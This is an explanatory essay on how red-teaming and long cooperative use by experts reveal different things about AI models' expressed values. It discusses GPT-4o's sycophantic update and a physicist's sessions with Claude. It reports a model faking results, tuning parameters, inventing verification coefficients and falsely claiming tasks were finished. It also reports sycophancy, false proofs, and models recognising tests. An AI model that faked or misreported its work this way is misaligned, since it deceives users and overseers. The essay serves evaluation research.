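# What cooperative expert use reveals about AI models' values that adversarial testing misses

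## Two ways of gathering evidence about a model's values

A large language model is a program that continues text, and most people use one as a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People ask these assistants questions that can't be answered without putting some considerations ahead of others, such as whether an essay is any good, whether to take a job in another city, or how far to respect a frail parent's wish to live alone. A model's expressed values are the priorities stated or shown in its answers. The term leaves open what values, if any, the model holds inwardly.

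Developers study the values a model expresses both by attacking it and by watching people work with it. The two methods draw on very different conversations, so they can produce different findings about the same model without either being wrong.

### From training to behaviour

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make an assistant in stages. Pre-training exposes a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to billions or trillions of examples of text and other content. An algorithm adjusts the numbers whenever the network makes a mistake. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check. The assistant's priorities emerge from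 these adjustments and are not written in line by line. Rewarding answers that people like may well teach a model to please them.

Asking a model about itself is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared twelve models' forecasts of their own behaviour with what they then did in nine behavioural evaluations. The correlation was +0.04, where 1 would mean that the forecasts tracked behaviour perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated to it. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (+0.28). The models also tended to flatter themselves. Llama-3.3-70B put its own rate of abandoning correct answers under pressure from a user at 0% in every school subject, although the measured rate varied by subject. The evidence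 therefore has to come from behaviour, and it depends heavily on whose conversations researchers choose to examine.

### Adversarial probing

Adversarial probing means testing a model with inputs chosen to make it fail. When organised, it is called red-teaming. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the name to American war games in which some soldiers played the Soviet enemy. The practice spread to computer security and from there to AI companies. Human red teams mostly look for content a company would not want its model to produce, such as hate speech, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Their members' expertise varies. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, once told several hundred untrained crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly in cybersecurity and content moderation,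 before it released GPT-4.

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so researchers also keep collections of hard prompts and run them against one model after another. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, compare four widely used ones. (A jailbreak, in the third row, is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.)

| Collection | Size | What counts as harm |
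|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | about 38,000 comparisons | outputs that people judge harmful |
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 adversarial strings | breaches of the model's safety constraints |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 30,207 question-and-answer pairs | successful jailbreaks and unsafe text |
| HarmBench (2024) | about 2,400 test cases | a standard list: violence, hate, self-harm and so on |

An answer that overpraises a weak grant proposal would hardly register under any of these definitions.

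An automated audit is a test in which one model simulates users and situations, and another scores how the tested model behaves. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are short plain-English descriptions of things to try. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan, sends messages to the tested model, and invents tools and their results. It can also roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript. The judge is one kind of grader, meaning a model or person that labels whether an answer shows a given behaviour.

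The first release came with 111 seeds. Many aim at dramatic failures, such as deceiving users, seeking power or resisting shutdown, but some aim at flattery and at encouraging a user's delusions. Audits therefore do cover friendly conversations, though the user is simulated and has no real work to finish. Their great advantage is that they can stage situations that almost never come up. In one series of tests, models worked as agents inside fictional companies, with signs of wrongdoing buried in the files. Some tried to report the company even when the offence was dumping clean water into the ocean, which years of ordinary office use might never have revealed.

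Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. Petri's weak point is realism, and Anthropic acknowledges that a model can often work out from artificial details that it is in a test. A model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model's good behaviour when it believes it is being tested is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

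### How red teams choose their harms

Before a model is attacked, someone has decided what counts as a success, and that decision limits what the test can reveal. The effect is visible in interviews that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conducted with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming collections. Ten of them reused existing collections and inherited the definitions of harm behind the prompts. One of the ten sampled mainly requests for illegal advice because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. His ranking may have been reasonable, but it meant he could learn very little about fake news from his test.

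People who build a collection from scratch still have to choose what to include. One team that wanted to test for social stigmas asked people and read papers, then kept the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner fixed 22 categories of risk in advance. A third read real attempts to break a chatbot and sorted them into six types afterwards, which leaves room for surprises but relies on one researcher's judgment. A large collection can still be narrow. A practitioner who used BeaverTails found that most of its harmful requests reworded the same few actions.

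Nineteen of the 22 studied only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer. In such a test, the prefix (the part of a conversation that a model receives before it writes its next answer) contains no earlier exchanges, so a failure that takes forty turns of shared work to develop cannot occur. None of the 22 worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one remarked that only professionals could judge whether an answer about making poison gas was accurate. All 22 had computer science backgrounds, fifteen were doctoral students and only three came from industry, so practice inside the large developers may differ.

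Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then simulated attacks. They write that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms its instructions did not name.

### Cooperative expert use

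Cooperative expert use is work with a model by someone who wants the work to succeed and can judge its quality. It often spans many turns or sessions. For example, a historian might spend a month working with a model on a box of letters she has already half deciphered.

An expert user brings real material, with gaps and oddities that no test writer would think to invent. She also works with the model for much longer than a single prompt. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's manner during long programming sessions, includes one session of 1,242 turns. It is less clear how much the length itself matters. The changes were common across the 23 models in that study but varied greatly between models, and they often set in early instead of building up, so a moderately long test might catch many of them.

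The expert's judgement probably matters most. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from the problem that flattery is hard to measure when there is no right answer to compare it with. Its four studies found that excitement, one component of flattery, was associated with positive perceptions of the AI. A user who cannot assess the work may enjoy the praise and report nothing, but a historian who knows that her third chapter is thin can notice that the model has called it superb.

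The expert user can also be wrong, or vain. She sees one model in one field, remembers what struck her, and can't repeat the month to see what would have happened if she had asked differently. Her observations can show that a behaviour exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs. Large studies of real conversations give better estimates of frequency, but they mostly record ordinary users, who are as well-meaning as she is but often can't check the model's answers as she can.

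### Sycophancy, value drift and steering

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the merit of the work warrant. For example, a student asks whether her essay is ready to submit, and the model calls it incisive and wishes her luck even though there is a hole in its central argument.

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean several related behaviours, and Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, call it a "fragmented construct". *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists some of the behaviours that earlier studies measured: accepting false claims, endorsing a user's conduct in a quarrel, backing the user's politics, and failing to question how a user framed a request for advice. A model could rarely accept false claims but often fail to question a user's framing, so two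 sycophancy rates are comparable only if they measure the same behaviours.

Value drift is a change in the priorities that a model or user expresses over the course of an interaction. For example, early in a long planning session, a model advises a site manager to delay a project to protect his workers. Sixty turns later, given the same facts, the model advises him to keep to the schedule.

Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, give this a simple measure. At each turn they score how strongly a model leans towards one of two competing values, say power or concern for others, and subtract:

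drift in the model = lean at the last turn − lean at the first turn

Researchers ran ten-turn conversations between open-weight models and a simulated user, and scored the models from their internal activity. Drift is the difference between the first and last scores, and it can also be calculated from scores that a grader gives to the answers. Because this method compares only the first and last scores, a shift that reverses by the end counts as zero. Models can drift without being attacked. In simulated conversations for *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models moved away from their usual assistant character when the talk turned to therapy or AI self-awareness, but only slightly during coding and writing. This gives some reason not to expect drift in every long collaboration.

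An example of drift in the user is a doctor who begins a conversation about an elderly patient by ranking the patient's independence above his safety. By the end, she ranks his safety higher, though she has learned nothing new about the case.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, looked for such changes in 200 American adults, ordinary users rather than experts, who wrote advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been prompted not to recommend anything. Afterwards, they gave more weight to personal interests such as achievement than did people who had read fixed AI-written considerations, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared one task later. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict whose values had shifted, so asking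 users whether a model influenced them looks like a poor way to detect its influence.

Steering means moving a user's text, opinion or decision in a direction the user did not choose, intentionally or not. (Engineers also use the word in a separate sense, for adjusting a model from the inside.) For example, a columnist who is undecided about rent control might accept a model's suggestions for finishing her sentences. Each suggestion adds an argument against rent control, and by the last paragraph she is arguing against it herself. Steering can happen without sycophancy, as it does here, because the columnist had no view to flatter. It can also change what a user writes without changing the user's values.

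### What each sample can measure

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers picked their inputs and what they counted as harm. The rate can therefore change even when the model stays the same.

A small formula makes the dependence visible. Sort all conversations into kinds of context. Then

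overall failure rate = sum over contexts of (share of conversations in that context × failure rate in that context)

Suppose 99% of conversations are ordinary and the model fails in 1% of them, while the other 1% are hostile and it fails in 30% of those. Ordinary conversations contribute 0.99 × 1% = 0.99 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and hostile ones contribute 0.01 × 30% = 0.3 points, which totals 1.29%. About three-quarters of the failures therefore happen to people who were not trying to cause them.

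A red team that samples only the hostile conversations would report 30%, about 23 times the overall rate. That figure is correct for the contexts sampled, but it does not estimate prevalence, the share of real conversations or turns in which a behaviour occurs, because the shares in the formula have to come from real use. Testing only hostile conversations can also rank models in the wrong order. A second model that fails in 20% of hostile conversations and 2% of ordinary ones would beat the first in the hostile test, but its overall rate would be higher, at 2.18%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that conclusions about which system is safer often go beyond what the attack success rates behind them can support.

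Estimating how often a model fails overall requires weighting its failure rate in each kind of context by that context's share of use, and some of those rates may be missing. Tests made up of single prompts, for example, yield no failure rate for long sessions with an expert. Records of real use can supply both the share and the rate, provided that the grader can recognise the failure. If the failure is a flattering verdict on specialised work, recognising it may take another specialist.

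Prevalence does not show the worst case. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about ten hostile ones, and the model would fail in about three of those. The overall failure rate of 1.29% does not show that the model fails in almost a third of hostile conversations. A sample may also miss rarer failures entirely. By Kaur's calculation, 520 clean prompts barely help distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The formula also counts all failures equally. If a hostile failure did a hundred times the damage of an ordinary one, the hostile 1% of conversations would account for about thirty times as much harm as all the rest.

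The shares can also change, because people who want to misuse a model adopt methods that have worked for others. If a published jailbreak raised hostile conversations from 1% to 5% of the total, they would contribute 1.5 points, compared with 0.95 from ordinary use, and nobody could have predicted the increase from last month's prevalence figure.

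## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the testers who doubted it

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after checking it with fixed tests, expert testers and a trial on real users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the review failed.

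The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

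Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, from late March, which took about a day. That version also had problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so a trial of the April update against its predecessor would have compared two sycophantic models.

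### What each step of the review measured

| Step | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, on fixed sets of prompts | mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | whether the model feels helpful and respectful in use | "slightly off", according to some testers |
| Safety evaluations | mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | did not stop the launch |
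| Frontier-risk tests and red-teaming, for the most advanced models or risky new products | help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, resistance to known harms, new risks | OpenAI reports none |
| A/B test, a trial of the new version on a small share of users | thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | users liked it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but most of them tested whether a model would help malicious users, so a model that praised a hopeless business plan could still pass them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. Its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it.

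That left the vibe checks, which are done by experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well and spend a good deal of time with each new model. Their work is close to cooperative expert use, except that they are examining the model rather than using it for a project of their own. They are experts in how a model should behave, but may know no more than anyone else about other subjects, such as cafes.

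Accounts differ on how much the testers noticed. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which ran the vibe check, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the update felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The model was too eager to keep people talking and validated them in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal objection. It still matters whether OpenAI overrode vague unease or a correct diagnosis.

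The other evidence all favored launching. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) estimates that a review like this produces hundreds of signals, and argues that researchers are trained to trust a measurement over a gut feeling. OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

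### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, scoring their answers with more than one reward signal. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

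This can happen even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points.

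Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training then does with such a lead. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In an idealised version of the process, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here e is about 2.718, and β is the strength of the training pressure. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all honest answers another, this reduces to

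new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward lead of flattery)

Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β is 5. With the main signal at 80%, flattery's lead is −0.4, the odds shrink to 0.034, and the model flatters about 3% of the time. With the main signal at 60%, the lead is +0.2, the odds grow to 0.68, and the model flatters about 40% of the time. A model that almost never flattered before training would change much less, because it would produce few flattering answers for training to promote.

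Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models, the programs that turn human preferences into scores, favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. When the researchers then had a model write several replies and kept only the best-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on those prompts and fell on the others. Selecting for high scores can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on whether the reward model favors agreement or correction.

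Some raters may reward agreement with a mistake because they share it. If so, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the problem is worst in this situation but did not test it. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman suggesting much the same about preference training in general.

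### Whether people really prefer flattery

The explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them needs some correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public datasets of people's choices between answers. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and scored how far each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model graded 41,783 examples, and it matched the majority of three human labellers on 275 of 299 test items. In the table below, each gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

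| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims (points) | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | real users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | annotators from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Much of the preference is also justified, since the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena for valid factual claims, where agreeing was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the broad claim that annotators teach models to flatter.

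They do much less to weaken OpenAI's explanation. Chatbot Arena is the dataset most like ChatGPT's thumbs data, because ordinary chatbot users judge the answers. Those users strongly preferred answers that endorsed bad moral claims. This is only suggestive, because the study included no ChatGPT ratings and did not train a model on people's choices. A dataset full of valid claims could also teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and the model might then agree with wrong claims too.

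Another experiment in the same study supports the idea that training enlarges a small bias. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an automated judge that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. After 10 steps, models trained with the value emphasised agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained with it suppressed. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points. The researchers had picked the 20 values they tested because these seemed likely to produce sycophancy. Among values drawn at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

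Users' stored memories may also have contributed. OpenAI said they made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. An A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss a problem concentrated among those with detailed memories.

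### How much weight a hunch deserves

Working with a model does not guarantee that people will notice what formal tests miss. The users in the A/B test worked with the model in good faith, on their own questions, and they liked it. But they were ordinary users, and a thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone, which is a poor measure of whether the praise in it was deserved. OpenAI made this problem worse by using the same kind of rating both to train the update and to approve it. A larger trial would have measured the users' approval more precisely, but that approval would still have been poor evidence that the model's praise was deserved.

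The testers knew what OpenAI wanted from the model, so they could ask whether it was too warm by that standard. Nobody had asked the A/B users this. The case is decent evidence that skilled judgement adds something to friendly use, but it is only one case, and people remember it because the testers turned out to be right.

Nobody has published how often such hunches are false alarms. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object on a hunch to 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so they would be right less than a quarter of the time. If they objected to only 5% of the good ones, they would be right nearly two-thirds of the time. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it could hardly have known its testers' true rates. Lambert notes that models that feel odd are common and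 that testers can convince themselves of either verdict.

But a hunch can prompt someone to write a test without having to decide the launch. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022 and had warned in a study that year, quoted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, that RLHF "does not train away sycophancy". The question about the cereal cafe was itself a small adversarial probe by someone who wasn't planning to open one, and it worked. Red-teamers could probably have exposed the problem before launch if anyone had asked them to look for flattery, so the episode only weakly supports the idea that sycophancy shows up only in friendly use.

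### What OpenAI has changed since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, or problems with reliability or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch review, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

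OpenAI soon had tests for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a sycophancy score that the company also used as a reward in training. On fixed conversations resembling real traffic, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A model trained to improve a score should do well on it, so the fall in real traffic is better evidence. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, welcomes the improvement but warns that this kind of training may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. Ratings from ordinary users would then be even less useful than they were in April.

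OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't compare GPT-5.6 with the earlier GPT-5 figures. It does include long simulated conversations that test for emotional reliance, and forecasts of other misbehaviour made by replaying real conversations. Commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

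OpenAI now documents smaller updates, and one of them involved a decision similar to the one in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety card for an August update to ChatGPT, reports a statistically significant decline on a simulated self-harm test, from 0.967 to 0.901, where 1 would mean that every answer complied with policy. OpenAI released the model anyway because its trial with real users had shown no increase in bad answers. OpenAI again gave more weight to results from real users than to a warning from before the launch, but this time it had checked the answers for the harm in question instead of relying on whether users liked them, and it published the discrepancy.

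In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that behaviour can now stop a launch. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026) writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sycophancy was not among the reported reasons, but deception was on the list of launch-blocking behaviours OpenAI drew up after the GPT-4o episode.

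## Scholars and scientists working with a model over many sessions

OpenAI's expert testers knew how a model ought to behave, but they had no project of their own at stake. Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, was doing his own research when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory, his speciality, in the last two weeks of December 2025. He released the paper on 5 January 2026. His guest post for Anthropic, *Vibe physics*, is an unusually full record of cooperative expert use, and much of it describes what went wrong.

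### A physicist and 110 drafts

The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris from a collision between an electron and a positron. Physicists usually predict it by adding up a series of smaller and smaller corrections. At the Sudakov shoulder, a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, the corrections stop shrinking and the predictions become meaningless, so physicists need a way to sum the problematic ones together. Schwartz picked the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He compared it to a project for a second-year graduate student.

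Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by GPT and Gemini. Claude worked from a plan of 102 tasks and kept a written summary of each one. After three days it had produced a 20-page draft whose plots agreed with a standard simulation, and Schwartz then read the draft carefully for the first time.

Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the theory match the simulation instead of finding the errors that caused the mismatch. Later Schwartz asked for a plot with an uncertainty band, which shows how far a prediction moves when certain arbitrary choices in the calculation change. Claude judged one of the three kinds of variation too large and dropped it, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz had asked for neither change, and he calls the plot faked.

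The most damaging error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Every later result in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and it looked so natural that Schwartz missed the error at first. He spent hours confirming what was wrong, then got it fixed with two sentences. The project took 110 drafts.

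### Failures of value and failures of skill

Only some of these failures are evidence about Claude's expressed values. The borrowed formula looks like a failure of skill, since nothing in Schwartz's account suggests that Claude withheld a better one. The missing uncertainty is different, because Claude didn't need to know more physics to say that it had left something out. A rough test is whether honest reporting alone would have prevented the failure. If so, Claude put pleasing the user, or making the work look finished, ahead of telling him the actual state of the work. The table applies this test to Schwartz's account.

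| What happened | How Schwartz noticed | Value or skill | Could a non-expert have noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude did 7 of a stage's 14 tasks and announced that it was ready for the next stage | checked the plan | value, or plain carelessness | yes, by counting |
| It tuned parameters until the plots matched | questioned a logarithm that looked wrong | value | unlikely |
| It dropped a source of uncertainty and smoothed the curve | found the plot too good | value | unlikely |
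| It wrote "verification" documents containing invented coefficients | challenged the documents | value | perhaps, by comparing them with the paper |
| It used the wrong factorization formula | worked through the physics for hours | skill | no |
| It missed terms in a standard procedure, as did GPT and Gemini | checked by hand | skill | no |
| Pressed for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want | saw that the answer had no justification | value | only with an independent way to check |

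Before Schwartz found the wrong formula, he reached a stage where Claude found no mistakes when he asked it to look for them. A non-expert might reasonably have stopped there, with a polished paper and the model's assurance that it was sound. The plots would not have revealed the error, because the final, correct one looks much like the fake.

Claude confessed quickly when challenged, writing "You're absolutely right—I cheated!" after hours of debugging. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schwartz was pressing for a confession by then. He also writes that Claude faked results in the hope that he wouldn't notice. His record supports the claim that Claude faked results, but it can't establish that Claude hoped he wouldn't notice. Blandfort and Pawar found that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and there is little reason to trust what models say about their motives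 any more than their predictions.

Failures of skill also go out of date quickly. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) describes setting AI companies a very heavy calculation from his former branch of theoretical physics. He chose it because he had attempted something similar and knew it was hard. Claude completed it about a month later. By October Schwartz himself had a different complaint, which he describes in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026). He had built a toolkit for exact calculations with Claude, which then found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The links were often technically correct but of little scientific interest, and he had to bring in experts from those fields to steer the work. A physicist can check the algebra in an ecology paper without knowing whether an ecologist would care about the result, so even a very good expert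 user becomes an ordinary user in fields quite close to their own.

Schwartz's main safeguard was to have the models check one another. They caught many errors, but for a few terms all three were wrong. *QEDBench* (2026) tested models as graders of university mathematics. GPT-5.2 Pro, a variant of the model that Schwartz used as a checker, gave a quarter of the marks to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide for economists who use models to write proofs, concludes that "verification must come from a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement". A proof assistant is such a source, because the program accepts a proof only if every step follows. Schwartz's simulation should have been one too, but Claude was free to adjust the theory until it matched the simulation.

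### Models that "prove" false theorems

Nobody can rerun Schwartz's two weeks with a physicist who expects a different answer. In mathematics, a researcher can run a similar test by asking a model to prove a statement that is certainly false. This is adversarial probing, though the request looks like a sincere user's mistake.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, started from more than 600 competition problems. A model that could see each solution rewrote the problem as a plausible falsehood. For example, a question asking which functions satisfy an equation became an instruction to show that a nonzero function satisfies it. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then refined the false versions and discarded the weak ones, leaving 504. Separate model calls graded the answers and matched human labels on 95% of a test sample. An answer counted as sycophantic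 only if it missed the flaw and offered a proof.

Of the ten models, GPT-5 "proved" the fewest false statements, at 29%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 the most, at 70%. Some of this must be lack of skill, since a model can't object to a flaw it doesn't detect. On the proof problems, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers in 47.7% of cases where it had failed to solve the true version and in 21.5% of cases where it had solved it. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the second figure, although a model that can prove a theorem may still overlook a small change to it.

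BrokenArXiv, a newer test, separates the two somewhat better. It consists of 87 false statements made by altering claims in recent research papers. A model passes if it spots the falsehood or admits that it has no proof, so it can pass without any mathematical insight. The table shows the results reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) beside the same models' scores on genuine research questions.

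| Model | Research questions answered correctly | False statements it did not claim to prove |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost equally good at research questions, but GPT-5.4 avoided giving a false proof more than twice as often, so skill alone doesn't explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to the model that Schwartz used, claimed to prove more than 95% of the false statements. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. But they show that a test with one prompt and no expert could find a habit much like the one that made Schwartz spend a week checking. His account also shows what forms the habit takes in real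 work, such as a smoothed curve, and how it grows under repeated questioning.

False-theorem tests contain only false statements, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) trained a small model on matched pairs of true and false statements. Its score on one official, all-false test more than doubled, from 40% to 87%. On a balanced test of true and false statements, it rejected 79% of the false ones but also 51.5% of the true ones. At those rates, if one statement in ten were false, only about one in seven of its rejections would be right. Schwartz's method of asking Claude to check again until it finds nothing new carries a similar risk, since a sycophantic model might report errors that aren't there.

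### A weak reading of a poem

A literary interpretation can't be false in the way a corrupted theorem is, but a scholar can still find out whether a model is just agreeing with her. The following case is invented, though the poem is real.

In George Herbert's "Love (III)", published in 1633, Love invites a guilty guest to a meal. The guest makes excuses, Love answers them, and the poem ends "So I did sit and eat." Suppose a scholar tells a model that she reads this line as a defeat, in which the guest gives in because his host keeps insisting, and asks whether the poem supports her reading. Some of the poem does, but much of it suggests otherwise. The model calls the reading persuasive. It notes that the guest tries more than once to decline, that Love says "You must sit down", and that the last line is six monosyllables with no word of gladness.

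All of that is true, and "persuasive" is a judgement, so it isn't false either. A grader who checked the answer against the poem sentence by sentence would pass it. But the answer leaves out that Love smiles and takes the guest's hand, and that the guest twice calls Love "my dear". Only someone who knows the poem well would notice these omissions.

So she opens a new session with the model's memory of past chats switched off and pastes in the same poem. This time she says that the last line expresses glad acceptance, then asks the same question in the same words. The model again replies that her reading is persuasive, now citing the smile, the hand and "my dear". It also describes the six monosyllables as peaceful, though an hour earlier it called them numb.

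Either answer alone would pass for decent criticism, but side by side they suggest that the verdict follows the user. They don't quite prove it, because the poem might support both readings, and an honest model could say so twice. For a firmer result she can ask for marks out of ten, sometimes presenting a reading as her own and sometimes as a stranger's. Invented marks might look like this:

| Reading of the last line | Mark when it is hers | Mark when it is a stranger's | Difference |
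|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Glad acceptance | 9 | 8 | +1 |

The difference estimates how much of the praise depends on who is asking. It is large for the weak reading and small for the strong one, because the strong one deserved most of its marks. A scholar whose ideas are usually good may therefore work with a sycophantic model for months and hardly notice. To find out, she has to red-team it briefly by deliberately offering it a bad idea.

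She would need several sessions of each kind, because a model's answers vary from run to run. She would also need to word her requests carefully, because "Make the best case for my reading" asks for advocacy, and a one-sided reply to it isn't sycophancy. Including a strong reading guards against the opposite fault, a model that marks everything down as Euston did. An undergraduate who had never read Herbert could carry out the procedure and learn that the model was agreeing with her, but she would still need someone else to tell her which reading was better.

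### The case for "pink teaming"

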